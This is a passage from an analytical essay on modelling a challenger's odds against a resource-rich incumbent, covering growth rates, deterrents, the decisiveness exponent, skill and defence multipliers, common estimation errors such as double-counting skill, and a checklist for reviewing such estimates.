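| Doubles every six months | 1.25 to 1 | 83%, 96% | 35%, 22% |

The challenger benefits from the later ratio only if it survives until then. If the incumbent is equally likely to attack today or in three years, a challenger that doubles every nine months has a 46% chance of surviving at m = 1, not 55%.

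Fast growth from the first day also requires the right factories, which today's economy would need years to build. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the conversion to those factories, because the economy can't make machinery any faster. If so, the 3 units in 10 that support the challenger's people would hardly slow its conversion, and cutting their rations wouldn't give it a growth advantage within three years.

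Today's robot production provides a rough check on the estimate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot. Output of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025, and the supply of precision gears currently limits output to roughly 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, the industry would reach that limit after five doublings, or two and a half years. Anyone who assumes six-month doublings for a whole industrial base should explain how the supply of gears would keep up.

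### Adding a deterrent

A deterrent adds a separate branch to the estimate, calculated with the earlier formula for the chance of surviving. The table covers ten years, with skill 2, defence 3 and a constant resource ratio.

| Ratio | No deterrent (m = 1, m = 2) | 20% risk of failure a year | 5% risk of failure a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 67%, 80% | 70%, 82% | 87%, 92% |
| 10 to 1 | 38%, 26% | 44%, 34% | 75%, 70% |
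| 100 to 1 | 6%, 0.4% | 16%, 11% | 62%, 60% |

At 100 to 1, almost all of the challenger's chance comes from the deterrent, and m hardly matters. The estimate assumes the same yearly risk at every ratio, although a 5% risk would be much harder to achieve against an incumbent with 100 times the resources.

Treating the deterrent as a multiplier would give a wrong answer for the chance of dislodging the incumbent. At 10 to 1 and m = 1, an extra multiplier of 5 reproduces the 75% chance of surviving, but it would also raise the chance of dislodging the incumbent from 6% to 25%, even though threatening retaliation does not help capture the incumbent's factories.

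### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the full case at m = 1, with 38% for surviving and 6% for dislodging, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Surviving | Dislodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's growth over three years | 30% slower to twice as fast | 24% to 83% | 3% to 35% |
| Deterrent over ten years | None to 5% yearly risk | 38% to 75% | No change |
| Ratio of committed resources | 10 to 3.3 | 38% to 64% | 6% to 17% |
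| Decisiveness, m | 0.70 to 3.42 | 41% to 15% | 13% to 0.01% |
| Skill | 1 to 3 | 23% to 47% | 3% to 9% |
| Defensive multiplier | 1 to 3 | 17% to 38% | 17% to 6% |

Growth has the largest effect on the challenger's chance of surviving, provided the incumbent allows three quiet years. Decisiveness has by far the largest effect on its chance of dislodging the incumbent, which it changes by a factor of more than 1,000. When the challenger is still far behind after all the multipliers, its chance is roughly 1 ÷ r^m. Doubling its skill then doubles its chance at m = 1 and quadruples it at m = 2, though the chance at m = 2 is much smaller to begin with.

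The range for m comes from Hwang, who estimated 0.70 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 from 188 observations from the Second World War. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding" and those above 1 "rich-rewarding", so Hwang's first estimate implies a poor-rewarding contest and the second a rich-rewarding one. Part of the gap may come from the inputs. Hwang used troop numbers for the older battles but Dupuy's combat-power ratios, which adjust for circumstances such as terrain, for the later ones. The calculation here also uses an adjusted ratio, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously. However, Dupuy developed his adjustments partly from Second World War battles, so they probably fit the later data too well. Both figures also describe battles rather than whole wars.

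### How such estimates go wrong

An estimate can easily count skill twice. The Dupuy Institute observes that better forces inflict casualties at higher rates, so a loss ratio or cost-exchange ratio from a real war already reflects some of the winner's skill. Suppose an analyst gives the challenger a multiplier of 2 because its strikes destroy twice what they cost, and another 2 for clever targeting, which is why the strikes do so well. The challenger's estimated chance of surviving rises from 38% to 55% without any new advantage. Supply can also be counted twice. According to The Dupuy Institute, Dupuy's combat effectiveness value includes logistics, so an estimate that uses it should not add a separate multiplier for better supply.

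Another error is to multiply only the factors that help the challenger. A long list of small advantages can produce almost any answer if nobody makes the matching list for the other side. For example, factors of 2 for skill, 3 for defence, 1.5 for surprise and 2 for cheaper weapons multiply to 18, which gives a challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's resources a 64% chance of surviving at m = 1. If the incumbent has better sensors, more computing for planning and no need to wait for human approval, each worth 1.5, these divide the challenger's total by 3.4 and its chance falls to 35%.

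Multipliers also tend to look more firmly measured than they are. One rule holds that a force advancing with five times the enemy's combat power will suffer about a fifth of the enemy's losses. The Dupuy Institute (2009) traces it to a 1958 US Army manual on controlling manoeuvres, where it was a convention for scoring exercises. Even values derived from records can change when someone checks the records. The Dupuy Institute reports that one set of German figures undercounted casualties by 17 to 20%, which made Dupuy's value for German effectiveness slightly too high, but that correcting the artillery count would raise it again. A skill multiplier with two decimal places is therefore no more reliable than "between 1 and 3".

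Statistical studies don't remove the problem. Jia and Skaperdas summarise a study by Rotte and Schmidt in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by 45 percentage points, about as much as adding nine to the force ratio would at the average rate. Posture had no detectable effect, which conflicts with a defensive multiplier of 3. Hindsight may have inflated the leadership figure, although Jia and Skaperdas cite a reply that this bias is probably not severe, because few of the scored qualities are strongly related to victory. Even so, an analyst who has to choose a number before a war can't rely much on leadership that historians recognise afterwards.

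The percentages follow from the formula and the chosen inputs, and are not forecasts. Very small values are the least reliable. Suppose the table gives 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the formula is badly wrong, in which case the true chance is 20%. The overall chance is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the formula is wrong. Uncertainty about m has a similar effect. If m = 1 and m = 2 are equally likely, the chance of dislodging the incumbent in the full case is 3.3%, almost entirely because m might be 1. The tables are more useful for comparing plans, such as whether to put a unit into fortification or growth.

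### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. **Aim and period.** The estimate should say whether "winning" means surviving or dislodging, and over how many years.
2. **Resources.** The ratio should use what each side can commit. If it already allows for slow mobilization by the incumbent, no later multiplier should do so again.
3. **Formula.** Find m, and check whether the multipliers are inside the power. Jia and Skaperdas put a defender's advantage outside it. In the full case at m = 2, moving the same 2 and 3 outside cuts the chance of surviving from 26% to 6%.
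4. **Defence.** The multiplier should help the challenger at home and hurt it when it attacks.
5. **Origin of each multiplier.** Ask which war or experiment it came from and what else that number already includes.
6. **Both sides' view.** Repeat the method for the incumbent. If the two sides' chances of winning the same fight add up to more than 100%, the estimate has left out factors against one of them.
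7. **Robustness.** Try m = 1 and m = 2, equal growth, and no deterrent. If the conclusion changes, the estimate depends on that assumption and needs evidence for it.
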